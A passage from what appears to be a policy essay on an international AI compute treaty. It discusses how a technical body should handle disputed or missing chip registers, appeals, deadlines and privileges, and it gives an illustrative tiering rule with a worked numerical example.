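The state would then have most of the heavy tier's duties without having to reveal its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues hope that technical methods will eventually let inspectors check AI models without seeing confidential information. Those methods still need substantial research, so for now the simplest protection is to limit provisional inspections to hardware.

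### Disputes, deadlines and privileges

The calculation is harder to apply when a state has filed a register and another member disputes it. Suppose the state declares 70,000 H100-equivalents and a rival says the true figure is 140,000. The technical body should treat the declaration as one piece of evidence and ask the rival for evidence that the body can check, such as serial numbers or shipping records. It should not split the difference, because either government could then shift the result by exaggerating.

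It would help if a technical body had two teams estimate compute independently, so that neither adjusted its figure to match the other's. The two analysts at ChinaTalk estimated China's compute this way, using different methods and not sharing their results until both had finished. The body could also interview data centre staff and protect whistleblowers, which Baker and colleagues think would need relatively little preparation.

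In the case Posner decided, the company that obtained the interim order had to post a $5 million bond to compensate the other side if the order proved wrong. A treaty could require a similar bond from a member that challenges another's register. This would discourage careless accusations, but a rich government might pay $5 million to see inside a competitor's data centre. The challenger should therefore see only the final count, and the inspectors should come from countries that both sides accept.

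The rule should also make the consequences of a missed deadline depend on who caused the delay. If a provisional heavy tier expired automatically and left the state in the light tier, an evader would only have to wait. If it had no time limit, a rival could keep an honest state in the heavy tier by delaying the technical body's work.

People who did not make the estimate should hear the appeal, and they would need to check for simple mistakes as well as biased assumptions. Epoch AI's world total was about 5 percent too high because it counted Oracle's chips twice, and in the worked example an error of 8 percent could decide the tier. Most duties should continue during the appeal, since a state could otherwise use the delay to finish a forbidden training run. The main exception should be any inspection that would reveal secrets, because winning the appeal afterward would not make them secret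 again.

If the heavy tier also brings privileges such as votes, a state with 60,000 H100-equivalents might withhold its figures, hoping to be classified as heavy. Silence would also be harder to interpret. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses companies that may find it safest to say nothing because they don't know whether their audience would prefer a high or a low figure. A government might similarly stay silent if it could not tell whether the privileges were worth the duties.

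The treaty could avoid this by basing provisional duties on the estimate but granting privileges, such as votes, only after verification. A state that did not report would then have the duties but no votes. This would also give states above the boundary a reason to report, which a heavy default alone does not.

### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration, and treaty members would have to negotiate its numbers. It assumes that classifying too low is four times as harmful as classifying too high.

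1. If a register is missing, more than 14 days late or subject to a challenge with evidence, the technical body publishes an estimated range within 30 days. Until then the state keeps its previous tier, or the light tier if it has none, but may not start a large training run.
2. The state enters the heavy tier provisionally if the probability that it is above the boundary exceeds 20 percent. It returns to the light tier if the probability falls below 15 percent or a verified count puts it below the boundary.
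3. A state that admits a counting team within 14 days of the estimate faces no penalties for 90 days and does not have to show its code or models. If the technical body has not finished by then, it has another 90 days. After that, the state gets the tier in its own register, if it has filed one, unless the state caused the delay.
4. A state that refuses the team has all the duties of the heavy tier, and members stop selling it chips. It can avoid this by showing that it lacks the 80 to 100 megawatts needed to run 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a war or sanctions keep the team out, the state can offer other evidence, such as power records, and the technical body recalculates the probability.
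5. A separate panel decides appeals within 30 days. Inspectors may not examine code or models during an appeal.
6. A verified figure lasts 90 days unless the state updates it.

Suppose the state in the worked example misses its deadline. The probability of about 25 percent puts it in the heavy tier, and the state admits a counting team. The heavy tier costs $4 million a year and the light tier $1 million, so the state deposits money at the higher rate. After 60 days the inspectors have counted 60,000 H100-equivalents. They check import and electricity records for signs of another 40,000 before accepting the count as verified.

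The state then moves to the light tier. It gets back about $500,000 plus interest, and its companies can start any training runs that the light tier allows. The companies have lost two months, but the inspectors have seen only hardware.

If the state's stock then doubles in nine months, it will pass 100,000 between the sixth and seventh months and reach 120,000 by the end of the ninth. A government that updates its register every 90 days moves to the heavy tier when it reports that it has passed 100,000. It receives any privileges once inspectors have verified the new figure.

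If the government instead hides the new chips and inspectors find all 120,000 after nine months, the technical body uses import records to work out when the state crossed the boundary. The state owes about $600,000 in fees for the ten weeks since then, plus interest and a penalty. If it completed a large training run during those weeks, the treaty could still require safety tests of the model and restrict its use.
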